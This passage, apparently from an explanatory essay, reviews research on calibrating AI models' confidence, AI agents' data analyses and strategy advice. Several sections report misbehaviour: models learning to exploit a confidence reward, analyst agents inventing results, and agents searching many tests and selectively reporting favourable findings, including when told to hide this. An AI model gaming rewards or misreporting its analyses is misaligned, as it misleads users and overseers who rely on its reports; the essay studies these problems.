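On familiar questions, the new reward almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) with little loss of accuracy. Telling the model trained only on correctness to reason about its uncertainty helped much less, lowering its ECE from 0.37 to only 0.34. On unfamiliar questions, the new reward halved the error to about 21 percentage points. The model trained with this reward also still gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

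Later work has looked at why the method falls short. Wang and colleagues explain that the usual training procedure samples several replies to each question, compares each reply's reward with the group's average, and makes the better replies more likely. If every reply gives a wrong answer with 95% confidence, they all get the same reward, so training doesn't favour any reply over the others.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence clusters on a few values even after calibration training, and that right and wrong answers share those values. Its method, CREDO, does not have the model write its confidence as text, so training can adjust the figure directly. CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared, on both mathematics and code. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written figure but also uses confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.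 *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach from a single best answer to a distribution of answers.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models can learn to exploit a badly designed confidence reward on realistic datasets. Damani and colleagues had warned about this but not demonstrated it.

Kalai and colleagues still see a case for withholding doubtful answers. A model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but some users would ignore the warning and act on the answer.

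### Questions without an answer key

All these training methods need somebody to mark each answer right or wrong during training. That is possible for a birthday or a mathematics problem, but not for the question about opening a second shop, because the result may take years to appear.

A training penalty can therefore replace only part of what a consultant learns from being wrong. It can teach a model to hold back on kinds of questions that have known answers, in the hope that the caution carries over to other kinds. There is some reason to doubt that it will, because Damani and colleagues found that calibration got much worse when they moved from one set of factual questions to others, and business decisions are even less like the training questions.

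The risk of losing a client also gives a consultant a reason to check the figures, ask for the accounts or turn down the job before any mistake happens. Penalties and promised rewards in a prompt can influence a model's reply, but if the shop fails, that doesn't affect the model's later answers unless the developer learns of it and uses it in further training.

Where there is no answer key, developers often use human ratings. Raters score a reply when they read it, so they can reward it only for looking right at the time. Suppose a rater gives a confident answer 1 point, or 0 if they spot an error, and gives a reply that admits doubt 0.7. A confident answer with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.6 if the rater spots every error, which is less than the 0.7 for admitting doubt. If the rater spots only a quarter of the errors, the confident answer averages 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. With these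 invented figures, admitting doubt scores higher only if raters spot more than three quarters of the errors.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that training on human ratings rewards confident replies regardless of whether they are correct. That is probably too strong. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such training reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which raters may well recognise. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the confidence stated by models trained on human ratings was better calibrated than their token probabilities. The danger of rewarding confident wrong answers is greater when raters can't easily check them. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them spot errors, and raters may have the same weakness.

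Replacing the raters with language models doesn't remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues note that automatic graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. More time and reliable sources should help raters with questions such as pension limits, where they can look up the rule. On the question about the second shop, even an expert with plenty of time can judge only the reasoning, because the result isn't known yet.

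## Data analysis: one reported answer and the alternatives left out

The owner considering a second shop can at least give the chatbot some data. A current model can analyse a spreadsheet by running code, so the sums are usually right. But the owner gets one result from one method, and another reasonable method might have given a different result.

Suppose the owner emailed a voucher to five customers and wants to know whether they spent more than five customers who didn't get one. The voucher customers spent $20, $22, $25, $27 and $106, and the others spent $24, $26, $28, $30 and $32. The voucher customers' average is higher ($40 against $28), so the voucher seems to have worked. But their median, or middle value, is lower ($25 against $28), so by that measure the voucher seems to have failed. If the analyst leaves out the $106 purchase as a probable bulk order, the average drops to $23.50,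 and the voucher again seems to have failed. An analyst could defend any of these methods.

An analysis path is a complete set of the choices that lead from a dataset to a conclusion, such as which records to keep, what to adjust for and which statistical test to use. Real studies involve dozens of these choices. Many-analyst studies give independent teams the same data and question to show how much the choices matter. In a 2018 study, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't. Two teams picked at random would disagree on this 44% of the time.

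### Nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets

Such studies take months to organise with human teams. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used AI agents instead. The agents worked on three questions:

- whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin, using the data from the 2018 study
- whether AI assistance makes programmers take longer over their tasks, using data from a randomised experiment
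- whether people who watch more TV news have policy views that match their stated ideology more closely, using US election surveys

Each task specified the quantity to estimate, so the agents couldn't disagree just by measuring different things, but they made all the other choices themselves. The agents ran on four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models), each with five versions of the prompt. One version was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible and one called it plausible. The fourth asked for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis, and the fifth demanded such evidence and told the agent not to mention this in its report.

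An AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results, which left 3,303. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs with the three milder prompts and more than half of the runs prompted to look for support.

Even among the runs that passed, estimates on the TV news question ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis also depended on the prompt. It was 34 percentage points higher with the most demanding prompt than with the sceptical one on the TV news question, and 66 points higher on the programming question.

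Bertran and colleagues write that separate runs often reversed the verdict, but they don't give an overall rate. The gaps between prompts imply a minimum. If the share of supportive runs is a with one prompt and b with another, a run from each will disagree with probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

which is never less than the difference between a and b. A run with the sceptical prompt and a run with the most demanding one would therefore disagree at least 34% of the time about TV news, and at least 66% of the time about programming. Runs with the same prompt can also disagree. If 80% of them support the hypothesis, two runs picked at random will reach different verdicts 32% of the time.

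Most of the shift came from asking the agent to search for support. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, so an owner who mentions a hunch probably does less harm than one who keeps asking for evidence that the voucher worked.

### Opposing beliefs, opposing conclusions

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, July 2026) found a stronger effect of beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents received a short paragraph stating a belief, followed by the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. They worked on four questions, about immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, 20 agents got one belief and 20 got the opposing one. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

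On all four questions, the agents tended to report results that favoured their assigned belief. Those with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration increases support for the welfare state, and those with anti-immigration beliefs that it reduces it. The two groups' estimates differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The gap among 42 human teams with opposing views was 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. A gap of 0.8 points remained among the agents even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real link.

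The agents' records show that both groups got nearly the same results in the first round. Their results diverged over the following rounds, and at the end the agents tended to pick results that suited their beliefs. For example, simple comparisons linked immigration with slightly lower support for welfare. An agent with anti-immigration beliefs treated this as a consistent finding. One with pro-immigration beliefs suspected that differences between countries explained the link, and adjusted for them. Many statisticians would accept either response.

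This makes the problem hard to catch in review. A different AI model passed 86% of the reports, and it passed reports on either side at about the same rate. Human experts reviewed 40 of the reports, and a majority passed 31. But the experts agreed only weakly with one another, so a pass doesn't prove that an analysis was sound.

It isn't clear why stated beliefs mattered more here than in the study by Bertran and colleagues. One reason may be that every agent had to try 100 models, which gave it more results to choose from. The studies also measured different things, and a verdict can change even when the estimates hardly change. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told agents to pick the defensible result that best fitted the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, but its overall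 verdict flipped.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there is no real effect. A single test of an effect that doesn't exist therefore gives a false positive 5% of the time. With k independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

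1 − 0.95ᵏ

For 20 tests, this is 64%.

Suppose a report gives a p-value of 0.03. If the analyst ran only that test, a result this strong would turn up by chance 3% of the time. If it was the best of 20 independent tests, at least one result this strong would turn up 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰). The report can read exactly the same in both cases. A reader who knows about the 20 tests can apply a stricter threshold, such as 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. A reader who doesn't know can't make this correction. (Different analyses of one spreadsheet overlap, so 20 of them usually carry less risk than 20 independent tests, but more than one.)

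Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often this happens with current agents. They simulated data in which every true effect was zero. One design imitated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each recorded at six and twelve months. They asked the agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". Given such requests, four leading agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1 Sol's was 88%.

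A single test chosen in advance would have been significant 5% of the time. Reaching a rate of 54% would take 15 independent tests, and reaching 98% would take about 76. The agents sometimes corrected for multiple tests, but not by enough, because they had decided which tests to count after looking at the data. Asking for a "compelling" finding encourages this kind of search, but business users make similar requests when they upload a file and ask for the most interesting insights.

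Gunsilius and colleagues add that the newest models seem to resist steering by stated beliefs. That wouldn't make the models' results reliable, because an agent with no preferred conclusion can still search until something looks significant.

### What readers and models don't get to see

An agent's report leaves out most of what the agent considered. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared the code with the written reports for 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the referee data. The reports revealed about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% in the human ones. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared only in the code.

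Publishing the code would fill those gaps, but it wouldn't reveal methods the agent never considered. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents measure trends in stock market data. All 150 fitted a straight trend line. None calculated relative changes, as 58% of the human teams in an earlier study had done. The instructions may have nudged the agents towards trend lines.

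A chatbot that doesn't carry information over between chats also has no record of what the user has already tried. An owner could ask about the vouchers in twenty separate chats, change the wording each time and keep the reply that looks best. Each reply would report a p-value calculated as if that analysis were the only one.

This is an argument from how chatbots work, and the evidence for it is indirect. Gunsilius and colleagues explicitly assume that the user doesn't change the prompt after seeing results, so their figures leave out this problem. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines research in which language models label texts, for example by political position, and a statistical test then compares groups of texts. By choosing among 18 models and a few wordings of the prompt, a researcher could get a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses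 that had no real effect. That figure shows what a determined user could do, which may be far from what users usually do. None of these studies tested whether a model becomes more cautious when the user mentions earlier attempts.

Published research has a similar problem called publication bias, in which positive results are published more often than negative ones. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right, and their tests detect 80% of real effects. If they test each idea once and publish only significant results, they will publish 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36% will be false. If they instead try 20 independent analyses of each idea, they will publish at most 100 true findings and about 577 false ones, so at least 85% will be false.

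Gao and Xiao found direct evidence that published papers leave out unfavourable alternatives when they reanalysed ten papers from a leading management journal. They could reproduce every main result, but the papers left out most of the analytical choices that were most likely to overturn their conclusions. Five papers included claims of robustness that their own data didn't support. The ten papers weren't a random sample, so the proportion may not hold for the whole journal.

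Miao and colleagues compared the results reported by human teams studying immigration with thousands of analyses that agents had tried. Of the statistically significant human results, 40% were as extreme as the most extreme 5% of the agents' analyses. Only 16.7% of the agents' significant results were that extreme. This fits selective reporting, but it could also happen if the agents tried a narrower range of methods than people do.

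These comparisons show omissions only within reported work, so they miss studies that found nothing and were never published. The claim that such omissions make language models overconfident also rests only on argument. Miao and colleagues point out that scientific AI systems learn largely from the published record and suggest also training them on unreported analyses, but they didn't test whether this would help. Popular business ideas may be similarly overrepresented in training text.

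### Trading rules that fade

In finance, a backtest applies a trading strategy to past prices to see how much money it would have made. Before relying on the result, an investor would want to know how many strategies, stocks and periods the developer tried. If a worthless strategy has an even chance of beating the market on any one stock, and the results are independent, it has a 1 in 16 chance of doing so on four stocks. A developer who tries 20 such strategies has a 72% chance of finding at least one that beats the market on all four.

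Many strategies based on language models had been through only short tests. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, list one tested on three stocks for three months and another on five stocks for six months. They built a testing framework called FINSABER and began by rerunning a strategy called FinMem over its original period, from October 2022 to April 2023:

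| Stock | Buying and holding | FinMem, original report | FinMem rerun with GPT-4o-mini | FinMem rerun with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% |
| Netflix | 43.1% | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% |
| Microsoft | 21.2% | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% |

FinMem beat buying and holding on three of the four stocks in the original report, but on only two with GPT-4o-mini and one, Tesla, with GPT-4o. The choice of model and assumptions about trading fees may explain part of the difference. On Microsoft, a standard statistical forecasting method returned 44.8%. That comparison is a little unfair to FinMem because this method was the best of twelve alternatives, and picking the best after seeing the results is another way of trying many tests.

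Li and colleagues then extended the tests to two decades and more than 100 stocks. They included companies that had since left the market, because testing only the survivors makes any strategy look better. The language models' advantage shrank considerably and often disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and took heavy losses when markets fell. Some of the models may have learned these markets' history in training, which should have helped them if it had any effect.

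A strategy can also fade because the market changes, so the decline doesn't prove that the original results were luck. These are older models, so the figures are limited evidence of how a current one would trade, but a six-month test on a few famous stocks is weak whichever model is used.

### Running many analysis paths

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. Five choices with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or paths. Running them all used to take a lot of work, but agents can now do it cheaply. In Gao and Xiao's system, one agent lists the options, another removes invalid ones before any results exist, a third runs the remaining paths, and a fourth checks the code. Testing 1,755 paths across the ten management papers cost a median of $56 per paper.

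The share of paths that kept both the direction and the statistical significance of the published result ranged from zero in two papers to 78% for one result in another. Sometimes the result depended mostly on a single choice. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the paths that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. A reader who knows this can ask which definition makes more sense.

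In a test with stock market data, Gao and Xiao asked agents how trading volume had changed over ten years. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be right, because if the price of a share rises by roughly 11% a year, people can trade fewer shares for more money. Running more analyses can't settle which measure to use, and averaging the two answers would produce a number that describes neither dollar volume nor share volume.

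Having the agents review one another's work barely changed the spread of their answers. Showing them the five top-rated reports brought many of their answers closer together, but largely because the agents imitated the reports. On the volume question, 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

The share of paths that support a conclusion is also easy to misread as the probability that the conclusion is true. If 90 of 100 paths support it, 60 of those may be near copies of one another, and the count leaves out any path nobody thought of. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the alternatives. It is twice the share of paths that give a result at least as extreme in the same direction. If 30 of 1,000 paths give an estimate at least as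 high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.06. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with more extreme beliefs would change the m-value even if the data and the reported result stayed the same.

### Logging and replaying the agent

An agent can record every analysis it tries, which human researchers rarely do. Miao and colleagues used such logs to see the two groups of immigration agents diverge. An owner who gets a log with the voucher report can see how many methods the agent tried. But the log covers only that session, so if the owner ran nineteen others and deleted them, the log will be misleading even though it is complete.

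Long logs are also hard to read, and mapping the choices helps. ForkSCOPE, the system by Balaji and colleagues, extracted 3,946 decisions from the code of the 223 referee analyses and grouped them into 317 questions that analysts had to settle. Only 17 of these questions were both common and seriously contested. The one with the most influence on the verdict was how to calculate standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate. A reviewer could start with that question instead of reading hundreds of scripts.

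Even as a description, the map is incomplete, since the 17 contested choices predicted only about 26% of the variation in verdicts in analyses the researchers had held back for testing. A map also can't identify the right choice or include options that no analyst used. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, apply the same idea to open-ended questions, such as whether we should fear death, and let users change the assumptions behind an answer. Their 15 participants said this helped them see the decisions involved, but the study didn't involve data analysis.

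Agents also allow a correction that would be impractical with people. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on many smaller samples of the data and check whether it chooses the same analysis again. They separate the samples where that analysis looks at least as good as it originally did from those where it looks worse. If the agent chooses it again in a share a of the favourable samples and a share b of the others, the corrected p-value is

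p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose the agent reports p = 0.03 and chooses the same analysis in 60% of the favourable samples (a) but only 25% of the others (b). The corrected value is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.2425) = 0.069, which is no longer significant. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups (a = b), the p-value stays at 0.03.

In simulations, this brought the rate of false positives close to 5%. It also revealed selection that wasn't apparent from the agents' own accounts. With the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

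The correction can require hundreds of reruns, and it works only if the agent returns to the same analysis fairly often. It therefore suits a narrow question better than an open request like "find me something interesting", where the agent may choose a different analysis every time. Every rerun uses the same prompt, so the correction can't account for an owner who reworded the question until the answer improved.

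### Committing before the result exists

Preregistration limits such searching by having researchers publish their hypothesis and method before they collect the data. This works poorly when a language model produces the data, because researchers can test as many prompts as they like before they register one. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest that researchers develop their prompt on current models, register it along with rules for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model released after registration.

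They tested this on two tasks with known answers. One was to find AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which they presumed people had written. The other was to say on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories, where the second day had no real tendency to be lower. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases with the reviews and 32 of 44 with the diets. In a run they preregistered, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared.

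The diet result may show mainly that lucky results seldom repeat. A false effect there meant that a model chose the second day for at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model that flipped a coin for each pair would do this about 31% of the time, so about 69% of false effects would disappear on the next model by chance alone. In the test, 73% disappeared. The test is still useful, and real effects survived a change of model about as often as they survived a repeat with the same model. Waiting for the next model would have taken about two weeks on average.

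The method protects against prompts tuned to one model, but it offers much less protection when the analyst already has the data. An analyst could search the voucher data for an analysis that shows a benefit, register it and wait for the next model, which would run the same calculation on the same numbers and get the same result. A researcher could also register several plans and publish only the one that worked, and readers would notice only if they checked the registry for the others. When a model only labels texts, people can do some of the labelling instead. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, relying on just 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, although an analysis with so few labels misses many real effects.

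For the vouchers, ordinary preregistration would work if the owner collected new data. Before sending next month's emails, the owner could pick the customers at random and write down that they will compare medians and keep every purchase. The plan might still be a poor one, even if the owner follows it exactly. If the aim is to increase total sales, the average is the better measure because the $106 purchase matters.

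## Strategy advice that changes little from company to company

Language models tend to give the same strategy advice to companies in different circumstances. Suppose the shop owner asks a chatbot whether to sell cheap bags to many customers or expensive bags to a few. The chatbot will probably recommend quality and a distinctive brand, citing the shop's location and customers. A discount chain that asked the same question would probably get the same recommendation, with reasons about discount chains.

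### Seven models, seven choices

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested how far this goes. They took seven common business dilemmas, each with two options, and had seven models choose, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. "Trendslop" is their name for advice that follows management fashion instead of the company's situation. The usual recommendations, as The Profit Elevator's *The Wrong Question* lists them, were:

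| Choice | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| Differentiation (a distinctive product) or commoditisation (a standard product at a low price) | Differentiation |
| Augmentation (technology that helps staff) or automation (technology that replaces them) | Augmentation |
| Long term or short term | Long term |
| Collaboration or competition with rivals | Collaboration, except from DeepSeek |
| Decentralised or centralised decisions | Decentralised |
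| Incremental or radical innovation | Incremental |
| Exploration (new markets) or exploitation (existing ones) | The models disagreed |

In more than 15,000 trials, the researchers varied the prompt and the description of the company. They asked for pros and cons, gave the model a detailed role and promised rewards for accuracy. For differentiation and augmentation, changing the prompt moved the answers by less than 2%. According to The Profit Elevator, reversing the order of the two options changed some of the advice but not the overall conclusion. Order may therefore matter mainly where a model's preference is weak.

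Changing the type of company, for example from a start-up to a conglomerate or a traditional construction firm, moved the answers by about 11% on average. If a model recommends differentiation in 95 of 100 runs without any context, a shift of 11 percentage points would still leave 84. The average could mean that every company description shifts the answer slightly, or that a few reverse it while the rest have no effect. The second pattern would be much better for users, because it would mean that some facts do change the advice.

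### Recommending both

When the researchers let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended both options. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study, calls this the "hybrid trap" and advises managers to treat such an answer as a warning sign. The concern comes from the strategy scholar Michael Porter, who argued that a company trying to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive usually ends up as neither.

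Whether doing both is bad advice depends on the costs. Say the owner has $100,000, a bulk order of cheap bags costs $80,000, and designing and advertising a premium range costs $70,000. Splitting the money evenly would fund neither. If the owner could try a few bags of each kind for $5,000, doing both would be a sensible first step. A chatbot that recommends both without a budget leaves the owner the hard part of the decision. Its advice is also hard to prove wrong later, because it includes whichever option succeeds.

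A company description may not contain enough information to decide between the two options. The best reply is then a question or a conditional answer, as with the pension limits, but a forced-choice test can't give credit for either.

### Why models might favour the popular option

Romasanta and colleagues blame the training text. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, they think models pick up the good or bad associations of business terms, so that "augmentation" seems progressive and "commoditization" outdated. A model trained on many admiring articles about distinctive brands would then advise nearly every company to build one.

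McBride's *Mean Articulation Machines* generalizes this argument. Training makes common patterns more probable than rare ones, and the selection step can then widen the gap. If 90% of the text on a subject credits Shakespeare with *Hamlet* and 10% credits Marlowe, a model with ordinary settings will almost always answer Shakespeare, even though it has also learned the minority view.

The effect of one common setting, called temperature, is easy to calculate. If a model gives one of two options the probability p, then at temperature T the selection step picks that option with probability

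p^(1/T) ÷ (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, this is just p. At 0.5, a 70% preference becomes 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, and a 90% preference becomes 99%. As the temperature approaches zero, any preference above 50% turns into the same answer every time. (A real recommendation takes many tokens, but the choice can depend on one or two of them.)

McBride thinks this matters more in strategy than elsewhere, because a company gains an advantage by doing something its competitors aren't doing, and valuable ideas are often unpopular. In the same paper, McBride also claims that language models can't produce scientific breakthroughs or other new ideas. That claim now looks wrong, because GPT-6 Astra solved unpublished physics problems that weren't common patterns in anybody's training text. The argument could still hold for strategy. Training on checkable problems can reward a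 right answer even if it is unusual, but nobody can check a strategy in the same way, so models may still favor the popular answer there.

A bigger difficulty is that frequency alone doesn't explain why the company description made so little difference. As McBride acknowledges, models reproduce what is common *relative to the prompt*. Much of the writing about discount airlines and supermarkets admires their low costs, so a model that repeats what people say about such companies should recommend low costs to a discounter. The explanation also has to assume that general business writing influences the model more than writing about the particular kind of company, or that the descriptions had too little detail to make the model draw on the more specific writing.

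The fashion explanation also fits one choice poorly, because business writers have praised disruption for decades but most of the models recommended incremental innovation. Researchers could test the explanation more convincingly by first rating how favourably business writing treats each option, then checking whether the models' choices follow the ratings. Post-training may also be a cause, since human raters may prefer agreeable, moderate advice. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions on the same seven choices would help to separate these causes.

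### When the same advice is wrong

A stable preference is an error only if some of the companies would do better with the other option. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier asked 65 models everyday questions. When the models were asked where to put $10,000, 98% of the answers that named a specific option recommended an index fund. Plenty of human experts would also give most people that answer, so the agreement doesn't indicate a fault.

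Although the best strategy depends on the company, a model that gives every company the same advice can still be right fairly often. If differentiation is better for 70% of companies, a model that always recommends it will be right 70% of the time. It will do better than a consultant who studies each company and gives far more varied advice but is right only 65% of the time. But the other 30% of companies get the wrong recommendation, worded just as confidently. A model that always picks the likelier option would also give the same reply fifty times out of fifty when that option has only a 70% chance of being right, which can be mistaken for certainty.

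Romasanta and colleagues didn't measure outcomes, so they can't say how many companies fall into that 30%. Their strongest example is the preference for the long term. According to the Duisburg-Essen summary, models recommended it even where short-term measures might be critical for survival. A company that will run out of cash in two months, for example, needs short-term measures first. For most of the other choices, a start-up or a conglomerate could reasonably choose either option. To find out whether the advice helps, researchers need to measure the results of decisions, as Allen and McDonald (2026) did with business simulations.

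Advice that would work for one company can also fail when its competitors all follow it. If ten bag shops in a town ask the same few models and all move upmarket, they compete for the same wealthy customers, and the best opportunity may now be in cheaper bags. Neely similarly argues that boards should ask which parts of an AI-assisted strategy paper a competitor couldn't have generated that morning.

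### Cases where experts have settled on an answer

Researchers can come closer to measuring errors by using cases for which experts have written down what a good answer must contain. Business schools have thousands of these. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) turned 238 of them into a test called BusinessCaseBench, described in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*. Its 615 questions range from valuing a carmaker to advising a hospital on a difficult promotion. They made a checklist from the instructor's solution to each question, and an AI judge marked the answers against it. Human annotators checked a subset blind.

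Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the checklist items and GPT-5.4 met 87.2%, compared with 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo, a model about two years older. The larger Claude Fable 5 scored almost the same as Sonnet. Sonnet met every item on 49.6% of the questions. The checklists average nearly 14 items, so if the misses had fallen at random, it would have met every item on only about 19% of the questions (0.884^13.6). The misses are evidently concentrated in certain questions, and a user who asks one of those may get a much worse answer than average.

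Spotting business opportunities was the hardest activity, with an average of 70.9%. This fits McBride's view but is weak evidence for it, because the average rests on four questions. The checklists also don't penalise false statements outside the listed items. And for every case, an instructor has already chosen the relevant facts and a clear question.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested what happens without that help. Each of its 223 tasks gives the model an ordinary request, usually with some documents, but the request points towards the wrong problem. In one task, a company pays its developers to find bugs, and the number found has risen by 316%. All 16 models praised the result. But the records show that 67% of the bugs were found by the same developer who wrote the code, so the company may be paying developers to create bugs and then find them. In another task, a sales executive who beats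 the target by 14% every quarter presents 50 pages of gloomy market analysis to argue for a flat target. The models negotiated a little over the number, but none asked why the executive might want a low one.

To pass a task, a model had to meet all of its core criteria, usually five. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate at 27.9%, and GPT-5.4 passed 21.1%. On the tasks it failed, Opus still met about 60% of the criteria for thoroughness, so many of these answers were competent but addressed the wrong problem. Every model could run code, which rules out simple arithmetic as the cause. The most frequent failure, which Maloo calls the "cooperative default", was taking people's statements at face value, as if nobody involved had anything to gain. A preference for collaboration over competition would fit that description.

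All-or-nothing marking exaggerates the weakness somewhat, as it did in Saturn's test of financial questions. Maloo also wrote the criteria around predicted mistakes, used an AI judge, and had no human baseline, so nobody knows how many tasks an experienced manager would pass. Maloo argues that the models know the relevant theory and fail only because they don't apply it unprompted. That is plausible, since the models can explain the theory when asked, but Maloo didn't rerun the tasks with hints to see whether scores recovered.

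Human experts did the marking in the test by Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*. Forty-seven professionals wrote 413 tasks from cases they had worked on, with details such as the works council's role in a German staffing decision. Two experts marked each answer without knowing which model had written it, and the marking took more than 4,000 hours. An answer solved the task if it met at least 60% of the author's checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on general quality:

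| Who answered | Tasks solved | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts (33 tasks only) | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 47.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 42.9% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 37.8% |

Of the five qualities the experts scored, reasoning was the weakest across the models and communication was one of the stronger ones. These answers, too, tended to be better written than reasoned. Arnal and colleagues didn't analyse the kinds of mistakes the models made, which limits what a user can learn from the scores.

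The gap between people and models is probably smaller than the table suggests. The people who gave the human answers had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew what the markers would look for. These writers also had to revise each task until Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, met no more than 60% of the task's checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. This favoured tasks that are hard for language models. The experts also often disagreed. Given the published rank correlation of 0.34, two markers would put a pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

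Arnal and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4-Pro mark the same answers. It ranked the models in the same order as the experts did, but the gap between its best and worst checklist scores was 34 points instead of 24. AI judges may therefore be good enough to rank models in the other two tests, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

So current models are good at answering a well-framed business question, but much less reliable when they also have to work out what the question should be. The owner who asks "cheap bags or expensive bags?" has already framed the question, perhaps badly, since the real problem might be the rent. However, none of the three tests directly shows that models ignore differences between companies. A direct test would take a case with an agreed answer, change the fact that decides it, and check whether the recommendation changes too.

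### Asking in a different way

Swapping the order of the options is the easiest check. If a model picks differentiation 90% of the time when it comes first and 71% when it comes second, an owner who asks once in each order will get two different answers about a third of the time (1 − 0.90 × 0.71 − 0.10 × 0.29 = 0.33). Different answers are a useful hint that the recommendation is unreliable, but they don't prove that the order caused the change. A model that picked differentiation 80% of the time in either position would contradict itself almost as often, so telling the two cases apart takes several runs in each order. Two matching answers prove even less, because a model can recommend the fashionable option both times.

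The order of options seems to matter little when one is clearly better. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested models on picking academic papers in a task with right answers. Changing the papers' order moved the accuracy of four models by at most 2.5 points. Signs of prestige, such as a famous laboratory's name, lowered accuracy by up to 32.5 points, and signs of popularity lowered it by 8 to 25.5. An owner comparing two suppliers would probably gain more by deleting "market leader" from their descriptions than by changing their order.

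It makes sense to ask the model to list the options before it chooses, because if a reply opens with a recommendation, the model generates all the reasons from text that already contains it. Romasanta and colleagues also recommend using models to widen the range of options. But when they asked for pros and cons, the models' preferences for differentiation and augmentation barely changed, so a longer list doesn't by itself lead to a different choice. The list may also be conventional. In Collier's experiment, models told to avoid the obvious answer all gave the same second answer. Their answers did change when they were given specific details about the user's situation or a random number to choose with. Collier's experiment is one person's work, and its result seems to conflict with the small effect of context in the trendslop study. The reason may be that a fact like "we have cash for eight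 weeks" bears on the choice more than a label like "a construction company".

Lists from several models are more varied. In KWBench, the two best models both passed only 26 of the 82 tasks that at least one of them passed, and the top eight between them passed 50.7% of all tasks. In BusinessCaseBench, taking the best of three answers to each question raised the score to 92.8%. But both percentages depend on someone recognising the best answer, and the researchers had checklists for that. An owner with eight replies can at least collect the concerns in them and look into any that appear in only one.

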